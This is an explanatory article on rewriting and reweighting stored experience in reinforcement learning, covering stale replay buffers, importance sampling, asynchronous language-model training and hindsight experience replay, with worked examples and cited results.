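# Rewriting stored experience in reinforcement learning: hindsight relabelling under a current policy or model

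## Why stored experience goes out of date, and which parts of it can be rewritten

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and observing the results. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment (such as a robot's joint angles or the position on a game board), takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and arrives in a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. The agent is not told which action was right, and has to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the long run.

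Collecting new experience is often slow or expensive, so many agents store their past steps and learn from each one many times. These steps go out of date because the agent has since changed its policy. Its partners may also have changed theirs, or a motor may have worn out. One remedy is relabelling, or rewriting, in which the agent changes one or more fields of a stored step to match the present before learning from it.

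### Values, targets and the replay buffer

What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Discounting therefore favours reaching the reward sooner. A value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under some policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy.

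Q-learning estimates Q from single steps. After a step from s to s′ by action a, with reward r, it moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. This is the one-step Bellman target: the reward just received, plus the agent's own current guess about everything that follows. More generally, a learning target is whatever number or action distribution a network learns to output for a stored state.

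Murphy works through a corridor of three states in which the agent earns 1 for leaving the last state in the right direction. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each update sets an estimate equal to its target. In the first episode, only the final step has a target above zero. In the second, the step from state 2 to state 3 gets a target of 0.9. In the third, the step from state 1 to state 2 gets a target of 0.81. The agent had taken that same step in both earlier episodes, with the same reward, but its target was 0 then because the estimates for state 2 were still zero.

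A replay buffer stores past steps, called transitions. Each transition records the state, action, reward and next state, plus the goal or message if there is one. The idea goes back to *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1992), which tested experience replay as a way to speed up learning. Training draws random batches from the buffer, which lets each transition be used in many updates and breaks up the strong correlation between neighbouring steps.

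The behaviour policy is the one that produced the stored data, and the current policy is the one the agent has when it replays that data. On-policy methods need fresh data because they learn about the policy that is producing it. Off-policy methods can learn about one policy from data that another produced. Q-learning is off-policy, and Murphy notes that it can learn from data produced by older versions of the agent's own policy, or even from the logs of a system that never used reinforcement learning.

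The bias of an estimate is how far its average would be from the true value if the data collection were repeated many times. The variance measures how widely the estimate would scatter around that average.

### What goes stale

Stored experience is stale when its distribution differs from what the current policies and environment would produce. For example, a warehouse robot might have an upper policy that issues commands such as "go to shelf 12" and a lower-level controller that drives the wheels, and it might receive radio messages from a second robot. At least five things in its buffer can go out of date.

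The agent's policy has improved, so it would now choose different actions and visit different places. The lower-level controller has also improved. The buffer holds a command to go to shelf 12 that ended in a collision at shelf 9, but the current controller would reach shelf 12. The other robot may have changed its code, so that a signal that used to mean "left" now means "right". A damaged motor or a heavier load may have changed the physical dynamics. If the agent stored learning targets along with its transitions, those targets reflect old estimates, like the 0 in Murphy's corridor that should now be 0.81.

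One-step Q-learning can live with an old policy but not with an old environment, and the reason is visible in the average of its target over many visits to the same state and action:

E(y | s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over next states, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the environment moves to s′. The formula depends on P but not on the behaviour policy, which determined how often the pair (s, a) entered the buffer but had no influence on what followed. If the environment has changed from P_old to P_new, the target carries a bias of γ Σ (P_old − P_new) max Q, plus any change in the reward. Collecting more of the old data does not reduce this bias. *GB-DQN* (2025), a method for changing environments, makes the same distinction. It applies no correction for old policies, but samples recent transitions more often because the buffer mixes data from before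 and after the change.

This tolerance applies only to one-step targets. A target that sums rewards over several recorded steps depends on actions that the old policy chose, and treating those as the current policy's choices produces off-policy bias. The convergence proof for Q-learning also assumes a table with one entry per state and action, and that every entry is visited infinitely often. With function approximation, it matters which state-action pairs the buffer contains. Murphy cites a seven-state counterexample by Baird in which every reward is zero, so the true value is zero everywhere. A linear function could represent that answer exactly, yet one-step learning from another policy's data makes its parameters grow without bound.

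Other learning agents count as environment. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, considered agents that each run Q-learning on their own and treat the rest as part of the world. From one agent's point of view, the probability of the next state is then an average over what its partners might do:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

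Here b stands for the partners' actions and π for their policies. When the partners learn, π changes, and so does the left-hand side, even though the physical laws stay the same. The same reasoning applies to the lower-level controller, because the upper policy's actions are commands and the controller that carries them out is part of P.

### Four responses to stale data

The simplest response to stale data is to discard it. *ReFlow* (2026), a system for training language models by reinforcement learning, limits the available samples to those from a fixed number of recent training steps. The buffer in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) phases data out more gradually, lowering a trajectory's priority as it ages and evicting the lowest-priority trajectories first.

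Discarding trades bias for variance. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the trade down for a single number describing the current dynamics. Suppose there are n_old observations from before a change and n_new from after it, all with noise variance σ², and the old ones are off by an amount M. An estimate that gives weight β to the old data has mean squared error

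β²M² + β²σ²/n_old + (1 − β)²σ²/n_new,

and the best weight is

β* = (σ²/n_new) / (M² + σ²/n_old + σ²/n_new).

With 1,000 old observations, 100 new ones and σ² = 1, the old data should get 91% of the weight if nothing has changed (M = 0), 48% if M = 0.1, and about 1% if M = 1.

Yang and colleagues then tested this on a simulated walking robot that learns a transition model, a function that predicts the next state from a state and an action. They compared replaying the full buffer with replaying only the newest 10,000 transitions. When the motors permanently lost half their strength, the short window raised the average return from 177 to 323. It lowered the return from 936 to 735 when nothing changed, and from 481 to 290 when the old dynamics kept coming back. A permanent 40% loss of motor strength was too small to justify discarding old data. A random sample of 10,000 transitions from the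 whole history did worse than the full buffer, so the benefit depended on keeping recent data. These are averages over five runs, and with a second learning algorithm the benefit after motor damage nearly vanished, while the harm under recurring dynamics remained. Discarding old data seems reasonable after large, lasting changes, but not as a default.

Age alone does not make data stale, though. *Policy as Data* (2026) describes a policy update whose ideal form averages feedback over past policies, so it uses old samples by design. Even so, a long window of past samples biases the estimate towards older policies, and a short one raises its variance.

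Another response is to tell the learner how old the data are. Foerster and colleagues observed that an agent's Q function would stop shifting if it took the partners' policies as an input. Those policies are neural networks, far too large to use as inputs. But the learner only has to tell apart the policies that occur in its buffer, so a small "fingerprint", such as the training iteration number, may be enough. With this fingerprint, their agents used replay successfully in StarCraft combat. But Ahilan and Dayan (2020), in *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication*, added a similar fingerprint in a task where one agent guides another by messages, and saw no improvement.

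An agent can also reweight a stored transition, leaving its contents unchanged but multiplying its contribution to learning by an importance weight. This weight is the probability of the recorded event under the current process divided by its probability under the process that produced it. If a partner had a 0.5 probability of taking an action when the transition was recorded and has a 0.1 probability now, the transition gets a weight of 0.2. Reweighting removes bias but increases variance, because the weights can become very large.

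The remaining option is to rewrite the stored experience, which Ahilan and Dayan describe as "using present information to correct the past". They object to discarding because it wastes experience the agent has already collected. Reweighting can waste it too. If a partner would now never send the recorded message, the whole transition gets zero weight, including everything it recorded about the physical world. Rewriting replaces the message and keeps the rest of the transition.

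### The kept part and the redrawn part

Nearly every rewriting method fits one scheme. Split the transition into a part k that the agent keeps and a part u that it redraws. The old process produced the pair with probability

p_old(k) · p_old(u | k).

Rewriting throws away u and draws a new value from the present process, given k. The result has the distribution

p_old(k) · p_now(u | k).

In Ahilan and Dayan's case, k includes the sender's observation at the time, and u is the message. The training program runs the sender's current policy on that observation and writes the new message into the receiver's record.

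Rewriting doesn't change the distribution of the kept part, so a buffer full of situations that the agent no longer meets stays that way. Rewriting also requires p_now(u | k). This is easy to get for a message, because the training program has the sender's policy. For a next state after a change in the physics, the agent needs a learned transition model, and any error in the model ends up in the rewritten data.

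To serve as u, a field must also meet the consistency requirement. An agent can safely change a field only if it also changes every other field that depends on the old value.

Goals can be rewritten because they don't affect how the environment responds to the agent's actions. In goal-conditioned learning, the policy takes a goal as an extra input, and the reward depends on whether the agent reaches it. Suppose a robot told to go to the loading dock drives from cell 4 to cell 5. The same wheel movements would have taken it to cell 5 whatever its goal, so the agent can replace "loading dock" with "cell 5", provided that it also recomputes the reward. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, give this as the reason goal relabelling works. They add that the relabelled data are off-policy, since the robot might have acted differently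 had it been aiming for cell 5. An off-policy learner can still use such data. A subtler problem, hindsight bias, arises when the agent picks the new goal based on where it ended up, because a lucky outcome then looks like a reliable one.

Motor actions do not meet the condition. If the agent changes "drive right" to "drive left" in the same record but keeps cell 5 as the next state, it learns that driving left moves it to the right. The current policy may well select "drive left", but the buffer holds no evidence of what would have happened. To repair the record, the agent would also have to sample a new next state from a transition model, which would leave little of the original experience.

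Whether a stored message can be rewritten depends on its channel. Ahilan and Dayan distinguish explicit communication, which travels over a dedicated channel and alters only what the receiver observes, from implicit communication, such as scattering breadcrumbs, which alters the shared world. A radio message is safe to rewrite as long as the agent also redraws any later messages that depended on it, but a trail of breadcrumbs is not, because later states of the world depend on it.

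### Fitting the label, or fitting the record

Two kinds of rewriting are both called relabelling, so they are easy to confuse. In the first, an agent keeps the recorded behaviour and looks for a goal or instruction that the behaviour would satisfy. In the second, it updates the record to match what would happen now, replacing an old message, next state or target with a current one.

*Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (2020) formalises label-fitting as inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from behaviour the task that behaviour would be good for. If the reward is minus infinity for any trajectory that ends away from its goal and zero otherwise, the only goal that can explain a trajectory is its final state. Replacing the original goal with the state actually reached is therefore a special case of inverse reinforcement learning. This kind of relabelling does not require stale data,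 and it helps with a recent failed attempt as much as with an old one.

Relabelling commands to a lower-level controller combines both directions. The recorded next state depends on the old command through the movements the controller made, so substituting an arbitrary new command would make the record inconsistent. The record stays consistent if the new command would lead today's controller to make those same movements. The agent therefore fits the label to what happened, but needs the current controller to find it.

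| Field | Source of the new value | What must change with it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A state the agent reached, or a goal found by simulating the current policy | The reward |
| Received message | The sender's current policy | Later messages that depended on it |
| High-level command | The command that best explains the recorded movements under the current controller | Any reward that depends on the command |
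| Next state | A current transition model | The reward, and any later steps the agent wants to keep using |
| Learning target | The current value estimates, or a new search | Nothing |
| Task description | A description of what the agent did achieve | The reward or the mark for success |

### From Kaelbling to the present

Changing the goal is the oldest of these ideas, or close to it. *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) introduced DG-learning for agents whose goal keeps changing, such as a delivery robot. It estimates DG(s, a, g), the expected number of steps to goal g if the agent starts in s with action a, and after each step moves the estimate towards 1 + min DG(s′, a′, g). Kaelbling's companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, pointed out that this update depends on how s, a and s′ are related, while "the goal is relevant only for bookkeeping purposes".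 So one step can update the estimates for every possible goal, whichever one the agent was pursuing. Kaelbling reported that this needed an order of magnitude less data than ordinary Q-learning when goals changed. However, the computation per step grew with the number of states.

Redrawing outcomes from a model has a separate origin in Dyna, which Sutton presented in 1990 in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*. A Dyna agent alternates between learning from the real world and learning from a model of it, and it keeps updating the model.

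Matthews and colleagues trace the goal-based line from Kaelbling through Horde (2011), in which many separate learners shared one stream of experience, to value functions that take the goal as an input (2015), and then to hindsight experience replay (2017), which substitutes a goal that the agent reached later in the same episode. By then most researchers had given up on updating every goal, because the computation required grows in proportion to the number of goals. Ahilan and Dayan applied rewriting to messages in 2020. Matthews and colleagues have since returned to Kaelbling's approach of updating every goal, using a network that outputs values for all goals at once. On a benchmark with 512 goals, learning about every goal slowed training by 34% compared with learning about one, but was 264 times faster than relabelling each transition 512 times.

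## Reweighting old experience with importance sampling

Reweighting, the main alternative to rewriting, uses a statistical method called importance sampling. It needs no new data, but its variance can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

### Why the weights work

Let x be a recorded event, such as one message or a whole sequence of actions, and let f(x) be the number that the agent wants to average, such as the return. The importance weight of x is w(x) = p_now(x) / p_old(x), its current probability over its old one. The average of the weighted records is

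E_old[w(x) f(x)] = Σ p_old(x) · [p_now(x) / p_old(x)] · f(x)

= Σ p_now(x) f(x) = E_now[f(x)].

The old probabilities cancel, so the estimate is unbiased even if the old and current processes are very different. With enough data, it will therefore be more accurate than an estimate from experience rewritten with an imperfect model.

The cancellation requires p_old(x) to be above zero wherever p_now(x) is, which is called the support condition. If the old process could not produce x, the buffer has no record of x to weight, and the estimate is missing p_now(x) f(x). An agent that sometimes acts at random usually meets the condition, but a language model may not. It produces text in small pieces called tokens, and many systems sample only from the most probable tokens, which gives all the others a probability of zero. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stale but Stable*, switched off one such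 filter in their experiments for this reason.

The denominator must also be the probability the agent assigned to the recorded action when it acted. *RTPO* (2026) describes language-model agents that act on a summary of a long conversation, while the training code computes probabilities from the full conversation. The resulting ratio compares the wrong distributions, which biases the estimate.

For a sequence of steps, the probability of the whole record is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. If only the policy π has changed, the environment's terms are the same in the numerator and the denominator. They cancel, as *PTR-PPO* (2021) points out, and leave

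W = ∏ π_now(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t).

One-step Q-learning can learn from an old policy's data without this importance weight. However, *Importance Sampling based Exploration in Q Learning* (2021) notes that Q-learning would need a correction if the sampling also changed the randomness in the environment.

### How fast the variance grows

Suppose a sender once sent message A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and has since swapped those probabilities. The receiver earns 1 after a B and nothing after an A. Its average reward would now be 0.8, but the plain average of the old records is 0.2. The weights are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for A and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for B, so the weighted average is 0.2 × 4 × 1 = 0.8, which matches the new average reward.

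The mean weight is 1, as it always is when the support condition holds. The mean squared weight is

0.8 × 0.25² + 0.2 × 4² = 3.25,

so the variance of the weight is 2.25. Estimating the mean weight with a standard error of 0.1 would take 225 records.

Over ten independent steps, the mean squared weight is 3.25¹⁰, or about 131,000, and the same precision would take about 13 million sequences. A typical old sequence, with eight As and two Bs, has a weight of 1/4,096. A sequence needs at least six Bs to get a weight above 1. The old sender produced such sequences 0.6% of the time, but they carry 97% of the total weight. A buffer of 100 sequences has about an even chance of containing none.

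The effective sample size measures how many records really contribute:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

Ten single messages, eight As and two Bs, give an ESS of 100/32.5, or about 3. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the ESS to predict when a language model's training is about to fail.

### The standard repairs

The most common fix is truncation, which replaces w with min(w, C) for some cap C. Ionides described it in *Truncated Importance Sampling* (2008), and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the exchange "a small bias for bounded variance". The size of the bias depends on the case. With a cap of 2, the estimate in the one-step example falls from 0.8 to 0.4, while its variance per record falls from 2.56 to 0.64. The truncated estimate has a lower mean squared error with fewer than 12 records and a higher one with more. Over ten steps,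 capping the whole product at 2 makes the variance tiny but cuts the mean weight from 1 to about 0.05.

Capping each step's ratio separately is gentler, but a cap of 2 per step still allows a product of 1,024 over ten steps. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) makes this objection to limits on single-state ratios, and instead moves the weights closer to 1 by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. A square root would turn 0.25 and 4 into 0.5 and 2. This also biases the estimate, which drops to 0.4 in the one-step example. Masking is harsher than truncation because it gives extreme records a weight of zero. With a threshold of 2, it would remove every B and reduce the estimate to 0.

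Self-normalisation divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

Σ w f / Σ w.

The result always lies within the range of the recorded values, whereas the ordinary estimate could be 4 in an example where no reward exceeds 1. The bias depends on the sample size. With a single record the weight cancels, so the average estimate is 0.2, the same as with no correction. With ten records the average is 0.70, and it approaches 0.8 as the buffer grows.

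Per-decision weights add no bias at all. They use the fact that a reward cannot depend on later actions, so the reward at step t needs only the ratios up to that step:

Σ γᵗ r_t · w₀ w₁ … w_t.

The later ratios average to 1, so leaving them out does not change the expected value. In the example, a reward after the first step has a mean squared weight of 3.25 instead of 131,000. The weight on a reward after the tenth step stays the same, so the method is less useful for tasks that give reward only at the end.

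Retrace, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2016, applies clipping to value learning over several steps. It corrects Q(s₀, a₀) by

Σ γᵗ c₁c₂…c_t δ_t, with c_i = λ min(1, π_now / π_old).

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, and δ_t is the gap between the one-step target at step t, averaged over the current policy's next action, and the current estimate. Once the estimates are right, every δ averages to zero whatever its coefficient, so clipping does not change the final answer. This assumes that the agent can store an exact value for every state and action, and that the environment has not changed. However, clipping reduces the effect of later steps on each update. If an agent's two actions had the probabilities in the example, c would average at most 0.4 per step, and the coefficient ten steps ahead would average at most about 0.0001. For anything further away, the agent has to rely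 on its own estimates, including their errors.

### Ratios between environments

The same algebra works when the environment differs and the policy does not. The policy terms cancel, and the weight becomes

W = [p(s₁) / f(s₁)] ∏ p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) / f(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t),

where p describes the environment that matters and f the one that produced the data. Ciosek and Whiteson (2017), in *OFFER*, call this off-environment learning. In their case the discrepancy is deliberate. A helicopter simulator can produce dangerous winds far more often than nature does, so that the agent gets enough practice with them, and the weights then restore their true importance. OFFER alternates between improving the policy and adjusting f to reduce the variance of the policy's updates.

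Ciosek and Whiteson tested OFFER on mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. Their version has a 0.01 probability that the landscape shifts and all penalties grow a thousandfold. OFFER learned to simulate this event about 80% of the time when the agent could detect it, and about 90% when it could not. At 80%, a rare episode has a weight of 0.0125 and a normal one a weight of 4.95. Over 48 runs, ordinary policy-gradient learning made negligible progress on the combined task because it rarely encountered the event that dominated the penalties, while OFFER did far better. OFFER also taught a simulated robot arm to avoid a wall that was only occasionally close, which the ordinary method did not. *FIRE* (2022) applies similar weights to rare server failures in edge computing.

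Here the weights reduce variance, because the program chooses f for that purpose. A replay buffer offers no such choice, since its f is whatever the environment used to be. The agent also has to know both sets of transition probabilities. A simulator can supply them, but a robot with a worn motor would have to estimate them. (Weights can also correct hindsight bias, where the ratio involves goals.)

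### Weights from other agents' policies

When the part of the environment that changed is another learning agent, the ratio is easy to compute, because the training program has every agent's policy. Foerster and colleagues used this for their independent Q-learners. With each transition, the program stores the probability that the other agents gave to their recorded actions. On replay, it multiplies the squared error of the Q estimate by

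∏ π_i,now(u_i | s) / π_i,old(u_i | s),

where the product runs over the other agents i, and u_i is the action that agent i took. A longer episode does not make this product longer, though a larger team does. The weight is exact only if every agent sees the full state. Otherwise the right target also depends on the other agents' private histories, which the ratio leaves out.

Foerster and colleagues tested importance sampling in a StarCraft battle between three or five marines and an equal number controlled by the game. Each agent steered one marine, saw only the area around it, and earned reward for damage to the enemy, plus a bonus at the end for the team's remaining health. Training ran for 2,500 episodes, and the share of random actions fell from 100% to 2% over the first 1,500. To control the variance, they clipped the importance weights to between 0.01 and 2, raised them to the power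 1/(n − 1) for n agents, and divided them by their running average. They compared this with the fingerprint method, which gave the Q network the training iteration and the current share of random actions as extra inputs.

They tried both methods with a feed-forward network, which sees only the current observation, and with a recurrent network, which also remembers earlier ones. They reported learning curves, which show the following pattern relative to plain replay:

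| Battle and network | Weights | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 3 against 3, feed-forward | Slight gain | Large gain |
| 3 against 3, recurrent | No gain | No gain |
| 5 against 5, feed-forward | Slight gain | Large gain |
| 5 against 5, recurrent | No gain | Clear gain |

Combining the two methods brought no further benefit. Plain replay, stale data and all, still beat having no replay in every setting.

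The weights did little because the agents became almost deterministic. If a partner's preferred action has changed, it would now take the recorded action only when choosing at random, which is rare. Late in training, most weights were therefore about 0.02 or less, and few transitions contributed much. With a fingerprint, every transition keeps its full weight, and the network learns how values vary with the stage of training. The recurrent network needed the fingerprint less because it could partly infer the stage from how random its teammates' behaviour looked. Foerster and colleagues confirmed this by predicting the share of random actions from the network's internal state.

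This test used heavily adjusted weights in a setting where they are only approximate, so it does not rule out reweighting for teams in general. But direct weights also failed in HIRO (2018), a method for agents with a lower-level controller.

### Delayed rollouts in language-model training

Reweighting is now common in reinforcement learning for language models. The policy is the model, each action is a token, and a rollout is a complete answer or a session of tool use. Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Prosperity before Collapse*, describe software tasks on which a single rollout can take more than 100 minutes. To avoid leaving chips idle, asynchronous systems generate rollouts on some machines while others update the model. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) puts the speed-up at two to three times. However, each rollout then comes from a version of the model that is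 several updates old.

Long answers make the product of ratios extreme. If the new model gives every token in a 1,000-token answer a 1% higher probability, the answer's weight is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. Even at zero lag the ratios are not exactly 1, because the generation and training software round numbers differently. *P1-VL* (2026), a model for physics problems, handles this by masking whole answers based on the geometric mean of their token ratios, which reduces the effect of length.

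Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems at a lag of 10 updates, capping the weight of each answer at 8. The effective sample size collapsed first. The model then drifted abruptly away from the one that had generated its data, and its accuracy fell. They made a second test, at a lag of 12, deliberately harsh by running it on chips that worsen the rounding mismatch. In it they truncated or masked weights at thresholds of 2 and 8, using weights for single tokens, whole answers and geometric means. None of these methods reliably prevented collapse. Training lasted longest with whole-answer weights capped at 8, while masking whole answers removed nearly all the data.

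Their own method keeps the cap of 8 but shrinks the learning rate with the square root of the effective sample size. It also subtracts a baseline from the reward, which they choose to minimise variance. It stayed stable at lags of up to 128, and compared with training on fresh data as follows:

| Task | Lag | Accuracy, fresh data | Accuracy, delayed data | GPU hours, fresh data | GPU hours, delayed data |
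|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143.2 | 89.6 |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134.4 | 92.8 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420.2 | 168.9 |

The accuracies are close enough to treat as ties, so the benefit is a saving of 31% to 60% in computing time.

Zheng and colleagues went further and trained only on data at least 256 updates old. Their baseline was GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. GRPO limits updates by clipping, which means ignoring a token once its ratio has moved more than 20% from 1 in the direction the reward favours. With stale data, average accuracy on eight maths benchmarks fell from 49.3% to 45.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 50.7% to 40.1% for a 4-billion-parameter one. *BAPO* (2025) also found more clipping and less stable training as the data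 aged.

Clipping caused much of the problem. It tended to remove tokens the model was uncertain about, such as words that begin a new step of reasoning. When Zheng and colleagues switched it off, accuracy rose well above that of the clipped runs, sometimes matching training on fresh data, before training collapsed. Their replacement, M2PO, masks the tokens with the most extreme importance ratios until the mean squared logarithm of the remaining ratios is at most 0.04. On a 32-billion-parameter model, this removed 0.06% of tokens, compared with 1.22% for clipping. The two smaller models reached 48.8% and 51.3% accuracy when trained on stale data with M2PO.

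These results suggest that very old data can still be useful, but not that its age does no harm. The main comparison is between M2PO on stale data and GRPO on fresh data, so both the algorithm and the age of the data differ. Huang and colleagues also tried M2PO at a lag of 12 and found it unstable, with almost every token masked at times. They suspect that the mixture of ages in their buffer caused the instability, since Zheng and colleagues used data of nearly uniform age.

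Many systems weight each token separately, which avoids the huge products but corrects only part of the error. A token's ratio accounts for the choice of that token given the preceding text, but the old model wrote the preceding text too. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, bound the remaining error by

2A (Σ ε_t)²,

where ε_t is the largest distance between the two models' token distributions at position t, and A limits how much better or worse than average a choice can be. If the drift per token is constant, the bound grows with the square of the answer's length. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* instead brings in the ratios of the preceding tokens, much as per-decision weights do. That 2026 paper reports a lead of 1.4 points over M2PO in its most off-policy test.

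Hu and colleagues keep the token weights but drop a whole answer if its average drift is too high. In one maths run, training stayed stable with this filter for 2,160 updates. When they dropped individual tokens at the same threshold instead, training collapsed by update 1,237, and accuracy on a competition benchmark fell from 51.9% to 26.3%. In a longer run at a lag of 4, the filter raised accuracy from 30.6% to 33.7% after about 5,900 updates. But at a lag of 8, a 30-billion-parameter model did about as well without the filter after 1,000 updates, so the benefit may only appear in long runs.

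Yang, Shi and colleagues found that a short run can be misleading. At a lag of 1, their benchmark score stayed near 0.30, while at a lag of 8 it climbed to 0.34 and then fell to about 0.14 by step 449. They narrow the clipping range for the 10% of tokens whose ratios have moved most. With this change and a fix for mismatched routing inside the model, the best scores on AIME 2024 were 35.8% at a lag of 1 and 34.8% at a lag of 8.

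Developers of large models generally combine importance weights with limits on the age of the data. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) and *Let It Flow* (2025) both describe truncated importance ratios. *DORA* (2026) limits how many versions the generating model can be behind the model being trained. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) masks the stale beginning of a long rollout if enough of the rest is fresh, and otherwise drops the rollout. Age limits can introduce their own bias. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that hard problems tend to need longer rollouts, which have more time to go stale, so discarding the oldest data may remove hard problems disproportionately.

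## Replacing the goal with one that was reached: hindsight experience replay

An importance weight can make a rare success count for more, but it can't help an agent that has never succeeded. This is common when the reward only records whether the agent reached its goal. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method, HER, that lets such agents learn by changing the goals in their stored experience. HER treats a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at whatever the agent reached instead.

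### How HER works

Suppose a robot starts in cell 5 of a corridor and has four steps to reach cell 9. The reward is −1 for a step that ends anywhere else and 0 for a step that ends on the goal. The robot drives the wrong way, through cells 4, 3 and 2 to cell 1, and gets −1 every time. Nothing in these rewards suggests that one action was better than another. With HER, the agent does the following:

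1. It stores the four transitions with their original goal, cell 9.
2. It picks a state that it reached, here cell 1, and stores a second copy of the transitions with that state as the goal.
3. It recomputes the rewards in the copy, which become −1, −1, −1 and 0.
4. It trains on random batches from both versions, using an off-policy algorithm such as Q-learning.

The step from cell 2 to cell 1 now has a better reward than the others, and repeated updates pass its value back to the earlier cells. The network takes the goal as an input, so it can apply what it has learned to goals the robot has never reached. The substitute goals get harder as training goes on, because an untrained robot reaches only nearby cells, while a better-trained one ends its failed episodes farther away.

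HER needs a known reward function, because the agent has to calculate the reward it would have received under a goal it was not pursuing. It also needs a rule for turning a state into a goal that the state satisfies. It doesn't need a transition model, because the next states are already stored.

HER also does not use the current policy when it relabels an episode. The relabelled episode shows how the robot once reached cell 1, but the current policy might take another route or fail to get there. HER changes the goal to match what happened and leaves the old actions in the buffer, so versions that sum several recorded rewards have off-policy bias.

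Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the substitute goals:

| Strategy | Substitute goals for a transition |
|---|---|
| Final | The last state of the episode |
| Future | k random states that the agent reached later in the same episode |
| Episode | k random states from anywhere in the same episode |
| Random | k random states from the whole of training so far |

The ratio k is the number of relabelled transitions for each transition that keeps its original goal. A replayed transition therefore keeps its original goal with probability 1/(k + 1), which is 20% when k = 4.

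### The original experiments

The first test was a puzzle in which each action flips one bit of an n-bit string and the agent has n steps to match a target string. Deep Q-learning, which represents Q with a neural network, solved puzzles of only up to 13 bits without HER and up to 50 bits with it. A 50-bit string has about 10¹⁵ possible values, so better exploration alone would not have found the targets.

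Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm with seven joints on three tasks. In pushing, the arm had to move a box across a table to a target. In sliding, it had to hit a puck so that the puck stopped at a target beyond the arm's reach. In pick-and-place, it had to lift a box to a target in the air. The object had to end up within 7 cm of the target, or 20 cm for sliding.

The learning algorithm was DDPG, which adapts Q-learning to continuous actions. Over five runs, DDPG alone solved none of the tasks, and adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states brought some progress only on sliding. With HER, DDPG solved all three almost perfectly. The future strategy with k at 4 or 8 worked best, and it was the only strategy that came close to perfect on sliding. Larger values of k worsened the results because too few transitions kept their original goal.

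The agent needed help to learn pick-and-place, so half the training episodes started with the box already in the gripper. The team later found that this was unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table. HER also helped when every episode had the same goal, although training on many goals was faster.

Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried rewards based on the distance to the target, but no agent trained with them solved any task, with or without HER. One explanation they offer is that such rewards penalize clumsy pushes, so the arm learns not to touch the box.

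On a physical arm, the pick-and-place policy succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. It had trained on exact box positions, but the real system estimated them from camera images. After retraining with random errors of about 1 cm added to its observations, it succeeded in 5 of 5.

### Why luck looks like skill

Hindsight bias makes a lucky outcome look like a reliable one, and a small example shows by how much. Suppose a risky move reaches goal g 25% of the time and otherwise strands the agent. Episodes last one step, g is always the original goal, and k = 4. Every success has the label g, since the original goal and the reached state are the same. A failure keeps the label g with probability 0.2, and otherwise its new goal is the place where the agent got stuck. The transitions labelled g are therefore made up of

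0.25 × 1 = 0.25 successes and 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 failures,

and 0.25/0.40 = 62.5% of them are successes. If a success earns 1, the agent learns a value of 0.625 for a move that is worth 0.25. More data will not correct this, and a higher k makes it worse. At k = 8, the share of successes is 75%.

The error can change what the agent does. Suppose that episodes are longer and the agent stays wherever the risky move takes it, so the 62.5% still holds. Suppose also that the agent could take a safe route that always arrives on the sixth step. With γ = 0.9, the safe route is worth 0.9⁵ = 0.59. This is more than the risky move's true value of 0.25 but less than HER's estimate of 0.625, so the agent would choose the risky move. Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *USHER* on a small grid, where a shortcut crossed an area with a 75% chance of stopping the robot. The agent learned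 to take the shortcut with HER and the longer, safe path with ordinary Q-learning.

Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a more extreme case. They added an action that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there for the rest of the episode. With 100 equally likely goals, this action reaches the right one 1% of the time. But with k = 4, HER replaces the goal with the frozen state in 80% of the replayed transitions, so all of these count as successes. So do 1% of the remaining 20%, which brings the apparent success rate to 80.2%. Blier and Ollivier proved that HER overestimates this action for every goal and every state in which the agent is not yet frozen. In their experiments, agents trained with HER learned to choose it every time.

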